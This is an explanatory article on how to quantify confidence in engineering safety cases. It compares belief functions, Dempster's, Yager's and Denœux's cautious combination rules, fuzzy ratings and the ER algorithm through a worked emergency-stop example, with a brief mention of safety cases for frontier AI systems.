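# Combining uncertain evidence for safety claims: belief functions, fuzzy methods and probabilistic arguments

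## What does it mean to be confident in a safety claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railway operators, oil and gas companies, defence suppliers and carmakers write them, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may go into service. The evidence is never complete, so readers must judge how much confidence the argument deserves. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate that confidence. One family of methods, evidential reasoning, uses belief functions, graded ratings and fuzzy sets, and most of these methods represent ignorance separately. Another family uses ordinary probability. The two can give different answers from the same evidence, partly because their numbers do not always measure the same thing.

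### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases began as a reaction against detailed safety rules. In the 1970s, a British committee on safety at work concluded that such rules had failed to make workplaces safe (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). The rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and lawmakers worked so slowly that many rules were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. A safety case instead makes the operator responsible for identifying the hazards, choosing the controls and arguing that they are good enough.

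*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) quotes a standard definition of a safety case, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for one application in one environment. This restriction matters because a metal press that is safe inside a fenced factory cell may be dangerous in a school workshop. "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers security and other properties.

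Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, lists three ingredients: a claim about the property of interest, evidence about the system, and an argument that leads from one to the other. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, use a skeleton with one top claim, two subclaims and three items of evidence:

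- **Top claim:** "The system is safe."
  - **Subclaim A:** "Hazard A has been eliminated." Evidence: items 1 and 2, say a test report and a design analysis.
  - **Subclaim B:** "Hazard B has been eliminated." Evidence: item 3, say a second test report.

The step from the subclaims to the top claim relies on an unstated rule, roughly "if all hazards have been eliminated, a system is safe", and on the assumption that A and B are the only hazards. Even if all three pieces of evidence are flawless, the top claim could be false because nobody thought of a third hazard. Logicians call such an argument inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Nearly every real safety argument is inductive, which is why we need to ask how confident we can be in its conclusion.

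Engineers often draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols. A rectangle, or "goal", contains a claim. A circle, or "solution", contains a reference to an item of evidence. A parallelogram, or "strategy", describes how subclaims support their parent, for instance "argument over all hazards". An oval marked A contains an assumption, such as "all credible hazards have been identified", and an oval marked J contains a justification. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to its support, and hollow-headed arrows attach context. An alternative notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, differs mainly in its shapes and arrow direction.

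The diagram makes an argument easier to read and challenge, but the GSN standard states explicitly that it does not make the argument true. GSN also leaves much informal. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts must decide whether a claim needs all of its subclaims or only one, and what to do when items of evidence conflict or overlap. Anyone who wants to calculate confidence has to settle these questions first.

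### Failure probability, confidence and vagueness

Three different quantities range from 0 to 1 and appear in the same documents: the probability that the system fails, the confidence that a claim about the system is true, and the degree to which a vague description, such as "well tested", fits.

For a protection system that acts only when something calls on it, engineers express the first as a probability of failure on demand. Confidence is a separate figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give an example in which the two stand side by side. A system goes through 4,602 test demands without a failure. The testers can then claim, with 99% confidence, that its probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic is short. If every failure probability was equally credible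 before testing, then after *n* demands without failure the confidence that the true value lies below *y* is

1 − (1 − *y*)^(*n*+1),

and with *y* = 0.001 and *n* = 4,602 this comes to 0.99. Twice as many failure-free demands would raise it to 0.9999. The software, and however often it really fails, would be the same as before. Only the assessor's position would have improved.

The 99% figure also depends on the testers recognising every failure and on the test demands resembling those of real use. An assessor who doubts either condition should be less than 99% confident, and has to judge how much less because the formula cannot determine it.

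Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor illustrates the trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it. The software in its main protection system was originally required to have a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. Engineers reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim about a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. However, nobody had stated how confident the regulators needed to be, or how far confidence in the original figure had fallen short.

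A developer of AI models has the same choice between a bold claim and a modest one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, consider the top claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The developer could instead claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, but would probably have to accept lower confidence. It could also claim only that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure, which is easier to defend. Confidence in that claim is a probability about a probability, which confuses readers. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such forecasts have been right 19 times in 20. The 95% measures the reliability of the forecasts, which are themselves claims about the weather.

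There is less agreement about what confidence measures. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats it as a subjective probability, the assessor's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Goodenough and colleagues think that confidence has little to do with probability in this sense, and illustrate this with a small program of four blocks of code. They consider errors so gross that any run through the affected block exposes them. If one block in a thousand has such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or 0.996, before any testing. A single successful test that passes through three of the blocks raises this probability only to 0.999, but it removes three of the four reasons for doubt.

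The example shows how much of the assurance comes from a general error rate and how much from work on this particular program, which the probability does not show. But, as Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge, the count of doubts removed depends on how the writer of the case divides up the argument. The program has only two paths through it, so if the argument is organised by paths, the same test removes one doubt out of two. It therefore seems best to define confidence broadly, as how strongly an assessor is justified in believing a claim. Subjective probability is one of several ways to measure it.

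Vagueness is a different problem from missing knowledge. Suppose an engineer finds that the tests exercised 85% of the branches in a program. People may accept that figure and still disagree about whether the program is "well tested", because the phrase has no sharp boundary. One remedy is to define such terms precisely. The GSN standard warns against "appropriate", "effective", "timely" and similar terms unless the author adds a precise meaning that someone can check. The other remedy is to let the terms apply by degrees. In fuzzy logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, truth ranges from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true), with every degree in between. The claim that the program is "well tested" might then be true to degree 0.8.

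That 0.8 is a degree of truth, not an 80% chance of something. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long controversy in artificial intelligence to confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of belief. The two combine differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* explains. In fuzzy logic, the degrees to which "well tested" and "well documented" apply determine the degree to which "well tested and well documented" applies; a common rule takes the smaller. The probabilities of two events, however, don't generally determine the probability that both occur. If a brake and an alarm each fail with probability 0.5, the probability that both fail can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the failures are correlated.

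### Chance and lack of knowledge

The difference between failure probability and confidence reflects an older distinction between chance in the world and ignorance about it, which engineers call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby give the number of sensors that will fail on a given mission as an example of aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about whether the evidence for some property of the system is conclusive is epistemic.

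In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) explain that a program's failure probability expresses uncertainty about which inputs cause failure and when they will arrive in use. This view has since prevailed, but they recall that some computer scientists considered such a probability meaningless, because a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. There are also doubts about the tests, the assumptions and the reasoning, and they argue that engineers neglected these for a long time.

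The two kinds of uncertainty meet when someone has to decide. Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure on demand, and let *f*(*p*) describe how the assessor's belief is spread over its possible values. The probability that the assessor should give to a failure on the next demand is the average,

∫ *p* *f*(*p*) d*p*,

and this average depends on how unsure the assessor is. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor whose most likely value for *p* was 0.003. That is well inside the band from 0.001 to 0.01 which an international standard, IEC 61508, calls safety integrity level 2. With a narrow spread of belief the average was 0.004. With a wide spread the assessor was only about 67% confident that the system belonged in that band or a better one, and the average rose to 0.01, the edge of the next band down. The best guess had not moved. A failure probability cannot fall below zero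 but can be many times higher than expected, so extra doubt pulls the average upwards. The exact figures depend on the lopsided curve that they assumed (a log-normal distribution), though a second curve of similar shape gave much the same result. For a safety decision, then, low confidence is itself a reason to expect more failures.

In *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, Dubois (2011) counts conflicting reports as a source of uncertainty, alongside randomness and missing information. Conflict is easy to mistake for ignorance, but an assessor with two contradictory reports is in a different position from one with no reports, even if both end up undecided.

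### How the methods express "we do not know"

In ordinary probability, an assessor with no evidence about a claim must still divide a total of 1 between the claim and its negation, often half and half. A probability of one half also describes a fair coin after ten thousand tosses, so the number alone does not distinguish the two situations. A probabilist can still express the difference, for instance by spreading belief widely or narrowly over the possible values of *p*, as above. Belief functions allow the assessor to leave some belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a noisy sensor pointed at a signal light, where some belief goes to red, some to yellow, some to "red or yellow", and some to "any of the three colours". With a true-or-false claim, belief can be for the claim, against it, or uncommitted, and total ignorance leaves all of it uncommitted. Subjective logic,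 a close relative, adds a base rate, the probability to fall back on where evidence is missing; Herd and colleagues note that 0.5 is a frequent choice. Fuzzy sets deal with the vagueness of words. "High confidence" may fit a value of 0.9 fully and 0.7 only partly, but a fit of 0.5 means a borderline case, not an unknown one. To record ignorance with fuzzy sets, an assessor needs a term broad enough to fit every value on the scale, or a separate entry for what nobody has assessed.

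### An example: the emergency stop

The methods are easiest to compare on one small case. The claim, about a machine's stop button, is "the emergency stop works as specified", and the evidence is a test campaign and a design review. In GSN, the claim is a rectangle and the two items of evidence are circles below it. For each item, the assessor divides a total of 1 among support for the claim, support for its negation, and uncommitted belief.

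| Evidence | For the claim | Against the claim | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test campaign | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Design review | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The figures are invented, but they could arise as follows. Suppose the machine stopped in every test, so no result counts against the claim, but the testers could not try every speed and load. The assessor therefore leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The reviewers found the design mostly sound, had a definite worry about one relay, and never received some of the drawings.

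None of these numbers is the probability that the machine will keep running when someone presses the button. The 0.2 is belief left unassigned because the tests give the assessor no reason to place it for or against the claim, not a 20% chance of a fault. The claim also covers only whether the stop works as specified. A stop that meets its specification can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong, so a full safety case would also need a claim that the specification is correct.

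## How do belief functions represent and combine partial evidence?

In the emergency-stop example, the three numbers for each item of evidence form a mass function, the basic object of belief-function theory. The theory grew out of a problem in statistics. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, supposed that we know the probabilities of one set of facts, and that each fact narrows down the answer to a second question without always settling it. Each possible answer to the second question then has an upper and a lower probability instead of a single figure. Glenn Shafer developed this idea into a general theory of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which is why many authors call it Dempster-Shafer theory.

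### Belief in sets of possibilities

An assessor first lists the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which must be true. For the emergency stop, the answers are that it works as specified or that it does not. For other questions, the list can be incomplete. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, remarks that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw some scenario.

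A mass function *m* gives every set of possibilities a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, and the numbers add up to 1. *m*(*A*) is the share of belief that the evidence gives to the set *A* as a whole and not to any smaller part of it. With two possibilities there are three non-empty sets, which correspond to "for", "against" and "uncommitted". With ten possibilities there are 1,023, although most of them usually get no mass.

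Denœux illustrates this with a murder case in which the suspects are Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20% of the time, saw the murderer but can only say that it was a man. If the witness was sober, the murderer is Peter or John, but if he was drunk, his report gives no information. The set {Peter, John} therefore gets a mass of 0.8, and the set of all three suspects gets 0.2. The 0.8 stays with the pair because the testimony gives no grounds for dividing it between the two men.

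The 80% is the chance that the report means what it appears to mean. Denœux, following Shafer, sees this as the main difference from Bayesian reasoning. Both approaches compare the evidence to a game of chance, but chance decides what is true in the Bayesian game and what the evidence means in the belief-function game. On this reading, the 0.8 for the emergency-stop tests is the probability that the test campaign establishes the claim, and the 0.2 is the probability that it establishes nothing about the claim.

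Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in *A* is the total mass that implies *A*, and the plausibility of *A* is the total mass that does not contradict it:

Bel(*A*) = Σ *m*(*B*), over all non-empty sets *B* contained in *A*

Pl(*A*) = Σ *m*(*B*), over all sets *B* that overlap with *A*

Belief and plausibility determine each other, since Pl(*A*) = 1 − Bel(not *A*). In the murder case, "the murderer is a man" has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1. "The murderer is Mary" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. "The murderer is Peter" has belief 0 and plausibility 1, because the testimony doesn't single him out and gives no evidence that he isn't the murderer. For the claim that the emergency stop works, the interval from belief to plausibility is 0.8 to 1 on the test campaign alone and 0.6 to 0.9 on the design review alone. For a true-or-false claim, the width of this interval is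 the uncommitted belief.

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, illustrate the advantage of a mass function with a system failure caused by one of three components. An expert gives component A a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about B and C. A conventional analysis might divide the remaining 0.7 equally between B and C, but equal division depends on how finely the analyst describes the options. Denœux points out that when probability is divided equally between two options, splitting one of them in two lowers the probability of the other from a half to a third. With a mass function, the expert can instead give 0.7 to the whole set {A, B, C}. The interval for A then runs from 0.3 to 1, and the intervals for B and C run from 0 to 0.7. The interval for A stays the same if C is split into two parts.

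Authors disagree about what such an interval means. Sentz and Ferson write that the true probability lies between belief and plausibility. Denœux rejects this in his textbook. Probabilities between the two bounds exist mathematically, but he gives them no particular interpretation because the masses describe the evidence, not the frequency of events. On his view, an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 does not mean "the stop has at least a 60% chance of working".

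### Discounting an unreliable source

An assessor may trust what a report concludes less than its author does. Shafer's remedy was discounting. If α is the probability that the source is unreliable, the assessor multiplies every mass by 1 − α and adds α to the mass of the whole set of possibilities Ω:

*m*′(*A*) = (1 − α) *m*(*A*) for every set *A* other than Ω

*m*′(Ω) = (1 − α) *m*(Ω) + α

Suppose the assessor learns that the instruments in the emergency-stop tests may have been out of calibration, and puts the probability of this at 0.25. The test campaign's mass for the claim falls from 0.8 to 0.6, its uncommitted mass rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and its mass against the claim stays at 0. Treating the lost support as uncommitted is reasonable for a faulty instrument, whose readings give no information, but not for a supplier who hides bad results, since a favourable report from such a supplier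 may itself be a reason for doubt.

The formula is simple, but the assessor has to find α. Sentz and Ferson note that the analyst must be qualified to judge each source's reliability and able to put that judgment into numbers.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions from independent sources. In Denœux's murder case, investigators also find a blond hair, and both John and Mary are blond. The hair only matters if someone had cleaned the room before the crime, which has a probability of 0.6. If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the murderer must be John. The belief that John did it is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, up from 0 with either clue alone. The remaining mass is 0.32 on "Peter or John", 0.12 on "John or Mary", and 0.08 on all three suspects.

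Now suppose that only Mary is blond. If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the murderer would have to be both a man and Mary, which is impossible. Dempster's rule therefore removes this case's mass of 0.48 and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.52, just as conditional probability rescales after ruling out a case. Mary then has a mass of 0.23, "Peter or John" has 0.62 and the whole set has 0.15.

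In general, for any non-empty set *A*,

*m*₁₂(*A*) = [Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*), over all pairs whose overlap is exactly *A*] / (1 − *K*),

where the conflict *K* is the sum of *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*) over all pairs that have nothing in common. If *K* is 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result. The order in which the assessor combines several sources makes no difference.

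For the emergency stop, there are six products:

| | Review: for (0.6) | Review: against (0.1) | Review: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests: for (0.8)** | for, 0.48 | contradiction, 0.08 | for, 0.24 |
| **Tests: uncommitted (0.2)** | for, 0.12 | against, 0.02 | uncommitted, 0.06 |

The products for the claim add up to 0.84 and the conflict is 0.08. Dividing by 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 gives about 0.913 for the claim, 0.022 against it and 0.065 uncommitted, so the interval runs from 0.913 to 0.978. With the discounted test campaign, the same calculation gives 0.83 for the claim, 0.04 against it and 0.13 uncommitted.

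Belief in the claim is higher than either source alone supported, because the claim lacks support only if both sources fail to provide it. The drop in belief against the claim, from 0.1 to 0.022, is more questionable. The calculation counts the reviewers' worry about the relay only in the cases where the tests establish nothing, which have a probability of 0.2. If the tests never put that relay under load, they don't address the worry and should not reduce it. The mass function cannot represent this because it treats the claim as a whole, so the assessor would have to split off a separate claim about the relay.

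### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

Three of the four products are contradictory: meningitis with concussion (0.9801), meningitis with tumour (0.0099) and tumour with concussion (0.0099). They add up to a conflict of 0.9999. Only "tumour" with "tumour" remains, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9999 gives exactly 1, which means complete belief in a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

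Sentz and Ferson restate the case as an engineering example. One expert blames component A for a system failure, another blames component C, and each admits a 1% possibility that it was B. Combining the two opinions with Dempster's rule gives full belief to B.

The effect needs at least three possibilities, so it doesn't occur in this form for a true-or-false claim, but a milder problem remains. Suppose one report gives 0.9 for a claim and another gives 0.9 against it, with 0.1 uncommitted in each. The conflict is 0.81, and after rescaling the result is 0.47 for, 0.47 against and 0.05 uncommitted. A reader can't tell from these three numbers that two confident reports contradicted each other, because two weak and partly conflicting sets of evidence could produce a similar balance. An assessor who uses Dempster's rule should therefore state the conflict next to the result, and look for its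 cause when it is large.

### Are the inputs to blame?

Defenders of the rule answer that it worked correctly but the inputs were wrong. By giving no mass to concussion, the first doctor ruled it out completely, and the second doctor ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both exclusions are right, only a tumour is left, however improbable it seemed. But a real doctor who suspects meningitis rarely means that concussion is impossible. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, thinks that nearly every state of belief should leave some mass uncommitted, if only a tiny amount. Even for a coin toss, he would give heads and tails slightly less than 0.5 each, since no real coin is perfectly balanced.

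Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation. *Zadeh Example*, a demonstration written for a statistics package, develops this argument. It reasons that the doctors were choosing from different sets of diagnoses, because the first considered only meningitis and tumour and the second only concussion and tumour. If the patient has what one doctor *or* the other diagnosed, the calculation gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and gives tumour a plausibility of only 0.02.

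This is a sensible answer, but it results mostly from the word "or", which changes the assumption about the sources. Dempster's rule assumes that both are reliable, while the remodelled version assumes only that at least one is. The disjunctive rule gives exactly the same masses without the remodelling. It multiplies the masses of every pair of sets, one from each source, and assigns the product to the union of the two sets instead of the overlap. So in this case, correcting the inputs amounts to choosing a different rule.

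Discounting is less drastic. Suppose the analyst allows a 1% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, independently of the other's. Dempster's rule then gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and only 0.015 to the tumour, which was certain before discounting. Sentz and Ferson list this lack of continuity, where nearly identical inputs can lead to very different results, among the rule's mathematical properties. In practice, the paradox comes from treating sources as infallible, which no safety assessor has reason to do. Sentz and Ferson also report that, for sources in severe conflict, Shafer himself suggested discounting each one and then averaging the beliefs instead of using Dempster's rule.

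A discount rate still needs a justification. If the analyst picks 1% because it makes the answer look reasonable, the figure doesn't measure how reliable the doctors are. The size of the conflict may be evidence that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Critics doubt that better inputs are enough. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* objects to what it calls the "dictatorial power" of the rule. In an extreme case, if one source gives a mass of 1 to a claim, the result is 1 even when ten other sources each give 0.9 against it. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit, the "Z-box", to combine Zadeh's two sources physically, and concluded that their measurements "clearly invalidate" the result of Dempster's rule. A circuit seems unlikely to settle this, because the measurements count against the rule only if the circuit combines signals the way a reasoner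 ought to combine two reliable testimonies, which is the question in dispute. Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, propose a replacement based on a probabilistic logic and also use Zadeh's paradox as the test.

### Yager's rule

The most prominent alternative, according to Sentz and Ferson, is due to Ron Yager. The analyst calculates the same products as before but doesn't rescale them. All the conflict goes to the whole set of possibilities, where it counts as ignorance:

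*m*(*A*) = Σ *m*₁(*B*) *m*₂(*C*), over all pairs whose overlap is exactly *A*, for *A* other than Ω

*m*(Ω) = *m*₁(Ω) *m*₂(Ω) + *K*

For the emergency stop, this gives 0.84 for the claim, 0.02 against it and 0.14 uncommitted. The interval is 0.84 to 0.98, compared with 0.913 to 0.978 under Dempster's rule. When the evidence doesn't conflict, the two rules give the same result.

For Zadeh's doctors, Yager's rule gives 0.0001 to the tumour and leaves 0.9999 uncommitted. This avoids the false certainty, but Sentz and Ferson point out that belief in the tumour is now far below the 0.01 that each doctor gave it, which may also seem odd. The result also loses the doctors' agreement that a tumour was very unlikely, because the tumour now has a plausibility of 1, while meningitis and concussion each have 0.9999. The disjunctive rule preserves that agreement, leaving the tumour with a plausibility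 of about 0.02. On the emergency stop, however, it gives the claim only 0.48, less than either source gave alone, and leaves 0.52 uncommitted. An assessor with two mostly favourable and trustworthy reports would lose good evidence by using this rule.

With Yager's rule, the final result can depend on the order of the sources if an analyst moves the conflict to Ω after every step. Yager therefore records the conflict separately until all the evidence has been combined, and only then adds it to the uncommitted belief.

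Treating conflict as ignorance also blurs Dubois's distinction between the two. Philippe Smets's version of the theory, the transferable belief model, allows the conflicting mass to stay on the empty set, where it remains visible. One can read that mass as belief that the true answer is missing from the list, which would be a useful warning about a list of hazards.

Toshiyuki Inagaki showed in 1991 that Dempster's and Yager's rules belong to one continuous family, with a parameter that determines how much of the conflict goes to specific claims and how much to ignorance. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing the parameter. This supports the view that no single rule suits every situation, which Pichon's *Belief Functions* (2009) credits to Dubois and Prade. Choosing a rule means making an assumption about the sources, and whoever writes the safety case has to defend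 it like any other assumption.

### Counting a test report twice

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which may be the more troublesome assumption for safety cases. Conflict between sources shows up in the calculation, but overlapping evidence can go unnoticed because sources that share material tend to agree.

Suppose the emergency-stop test report appears in the safety case a second time, perhaps as an appendix to a supplier's certificate, and the assessor treats the two as separate evidence. Combining the report with itself raises the belief in the claim from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Nobody has run another test. Adding the design review then gives the following results:

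| Times the test report is counted | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.913 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| Twice | 0.982 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Three times | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The repetition has also nearly erased the reviewers' worry about the relay. Yager's rule doesn't help, because a report with all its support on one side doesn't conflict with a copy of itself.

Partial overlap between sources is more common than exact copying and harder to judge. Denœux notes in a 2007 paper that Dempster himself found it difficult to say what independence means in practice. The general idea is that no elementary piece of evidence should count twice. Random samples that don't overlap satisfy this, but the opinions of experts with shared experience do not. In the emergency-stop example, the reasons that could make the tests worthless must be unrelated to the reasons that could make the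 review worthless. If both teams worked from the same incorrect drawing, that one mistake would undermine both the tests and the review.

### The cautious rule

An analyst who can describe the dependence between two sources mathematically can build it into the combination, but often nobody can describe it. Denœux designed the cautious rule for reliable sources that may overlap to an unknown extent.

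The rule first breaks each mass function down into simple pieces, each of which supports one set and leaves the rest of its belief uncommitted. For a true-or-false claim there are two pieces, one for the claim and one against it. Each has a weight, and a lower weight means stronger evidence. If a source gives *b* for the claim, *d* against it and *u* uncommitted, the weights are

*w*(for) = *u* / (*b* + *u*) and *w*(against) = *u* / (*d* + *u*).

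For the emergency stop, the test campaign has a weight of 0.2 for the claim and 1 against it, and the design review has a weight of 0.33 for it and 0.75 against it. A smaller weight means stronger evidence, and a weight of 1 means no evidence. Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights on each side. The cautious rule takes the smaller weight on each side, so only the strongest evidence counts. Here it gives 0.2 for the claim, from the tests, and 0.75 against it, from the review.

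The last step is to recombine the two pieces. One gives 0.8 to the claim and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, and the other gives 0.25 to the claim's negation and leaves 0.75 uncommitted. Multiplying each value in one piece by each value in the other gives 0.6 for the claim, 0.05 against it, 0.15 uncommitted and 0.2 contradictory. Removing the contradictory part and rescaling the rest, as in Dempster's rule, gives 0.75 for the claim, 0.0625 against it and 0.1875 uncommitted.

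That is less support than the tests provide on their own. The review's favourable findings might repeat what the tests already showed, so they add nothing, while the doubt it raises about the relay is new and counts in full. Adding a second or third copy of the test report does not change the figures, because the smaller of two equal weights is that same weight. When two reports share one source and each add something of their own, the rule also correctly counts the shared part only once.

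The cautious rule requires every source to leave some belief uncommitted, so it cannot combine the opinions of Zadeh's doctors without first changing them. It also does not increase support when independent sources agree. If two independent laboratories each test the emergency stop and each provide support of 0.8, the cautious rule gives a combined support of 0.8, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.96.

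Denœux also defined an infinite family of intermediate rules, and Pichon found that such rules improved accuracy in some classification tasks, where the computer could tune the rule on examples with known answers. A safety assessor rarely has past arguments whose conclusions later proved true or false, so a practical course is to calculate the result under both assumptions. For the emergency stop, belief in the claim is 0.913 if the tests and the review are independent and 0.75 under the cautious rule. If these two figures would lead to different decisions, the assessor needs to find out what the two teams had in common.

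## How do graded assessments and fuzzy terms turn judgments into a result?

Dempster's rule has no parameter for the importance of each source, and the emergency-stop example allows only two answers, "works" and "does not work". Safety assessors, however, may consider a test campaign more important than a design review, and they often prefer to rate things on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Several methods start from these ratings. Some attach belief to the grades, some use fuzzy sets to give the words a numerical meaning, and some do both.

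### The ER algorithm

The ER algorithm comes from decision analysis, which compares options that have many good and bad points. *On the evidential reasoning algorithm for multiple attribute decision analysis under uncertainty* (Yang and Xu, 2002) presents the algorithm and uses it to evaluate motorcycles. *Multiple-Attribute Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Huynh, Nakamori and colleagues, 2006) uses the same example. An expert rates a motorcycle's stopping power as "average" with a belief of 0.3 and "good" with a belief of 0.6. The remaining 0.1 stays unassigned because some information is missing. The algorithm merges this rating with those for braking stability and feel to rate the brakes, then merges the brakes' rating with those for handling and transmission.

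Such a rating is a mass function in which belief goes either to single grades or to the whole scale. The new element is the weight. Each item has a weight *w* that expresses its relative importance, and the weights of all the items add up to 1. If β(*H*) is the belief that an item gives to grade *H*, the algorithm first splits the item's mass into three parts:

*m*(*H*) = *w* β(*H*), for each grade *H*

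*g* = *w* (1 − Σ β(*H*))

*r* = 1 − *w*

The gap *g* is unassigned because the assessor did not know enough to finish the rating, while the reserve *r* is unassigned to leave room for the other items. An item with a complete rating has no gap but still has a reserve.

The algorithm then combines two items with Dempster's rule. If *u* = *g* + *r* is an item's total unassigned mass and *K* is the conflict, which is the total product of masses on different grades, then

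*m*₁₂(*H*) = [*m*₁(*H*) *m*₂(*H*) + *m*₁(*H*) *u*₂ + *u*₁ *m*₂(*H*)] / (1 − *K*)

*r*₁₂ = *r*₁ *r*₂ / (1 − *K*)

*g*₁₂ = (*u*₁ *u*₂ − *r*₁ *r*₂) / (1 − *K*)

The algorithm adds further items in the same way, one at a time. After the last item, the reserve is no longer needed, so the algorithm removes it and divides everything else by 1 − *r*. The gap stays in the result as uncommitted belief.

For the emergency stop there are two grades, "for" and "against". With equal weights of 0.5, the conflict is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the calculation runs as follows:

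| | For | Against | Gap | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test campaign, weighted | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Design review, weighted | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.143 | 0.255 |
| After removing the reserve | 0.767 | 0.041 | 0.192 | – |

Dempster's rule alone gave 0.913 for the claim. The ER algorithm gave 0.767, which is below even the 0.8 from the tests by themselves. Huynh and colleagues showed why by rewriting the algorithm in terms of belief functions. A weight of 0.5 has the same effect as discounting a source that is unreliable half the time, so the two reports reinforce each other much less. The product of their support for the claim falls from 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 before weighting to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 after it. Removing the reserve rescales the result but doesn't restore the lost reinforcement, so the answer is fairly close to the two reports' average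 of 0.7.

The same effect limits how far agreement can raise support for a claim. Suppose several independent laboratories each assign 0.8 to the claim and leave 0.2 uncommitted. With equal weights, combining two laboratories gives 0.853 and combining three gives 0.861. Adding more never raises the figure above 0.872, because each added laboratory reduces the weight of the others. Under Dempster's rule, the figure would approach 1. The limit gives some protection against double counting. If the emergency-stop test report appears twice and each of the three items has a weight of one third, support for the claim rises from 0.767 to 0.805. Dempster's rule gave 0.982 in that case.

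Whether weak reinforcement is a fault depends on the question. A motorcycle's good handling is no reason to think its brakes are good, so some kind of averaging makes sense when combining those two assessments. But two independent tests of the same emergency stop should count for more than one. Huynh and colleagues distinguish an overall quality that depends on all its parts at once from one that depends on a single, unknown part. They think weights that add up to 1 suit the single-part case but may not suit the other.

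Averaging is riskier when the items are subclaims that must all be true. Suppose we are certain that hazard A has been eliminated and hazard B has not. With equal weights, the ER algorithm gives 0.5 to "safe" and 0.5 to "unsafe", even though the system still has a known hazard.

The weights also affect the result. If the test campaign has a weight of 0.8 and the design review 0.2, support for the emergency stop is 0.81. Swapping the weights lowers support to 0.67 and raises belief against the claim from 0.009 to 0.081. An assessor therefore needs a reason for the weights that doesn't depend on which result looks better.

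### Four axioms

Yang and Xu justified their algorithm with four axioms that, in their view, any rational way of merging ratings should satisfy:

1. Independence: if no item gives any belief to a grade, the result gives none to it either.
2. Consensus: if every item gives full belief to the same grade, so does the result.
3. Completeness: if every item spreads all its belief over the same few grades, so does the result.
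4. Incompleteness: if any item leaves some belief unassigned, so does the result.

"Independence" here has nothing to do with whether the sources are independent of each other.

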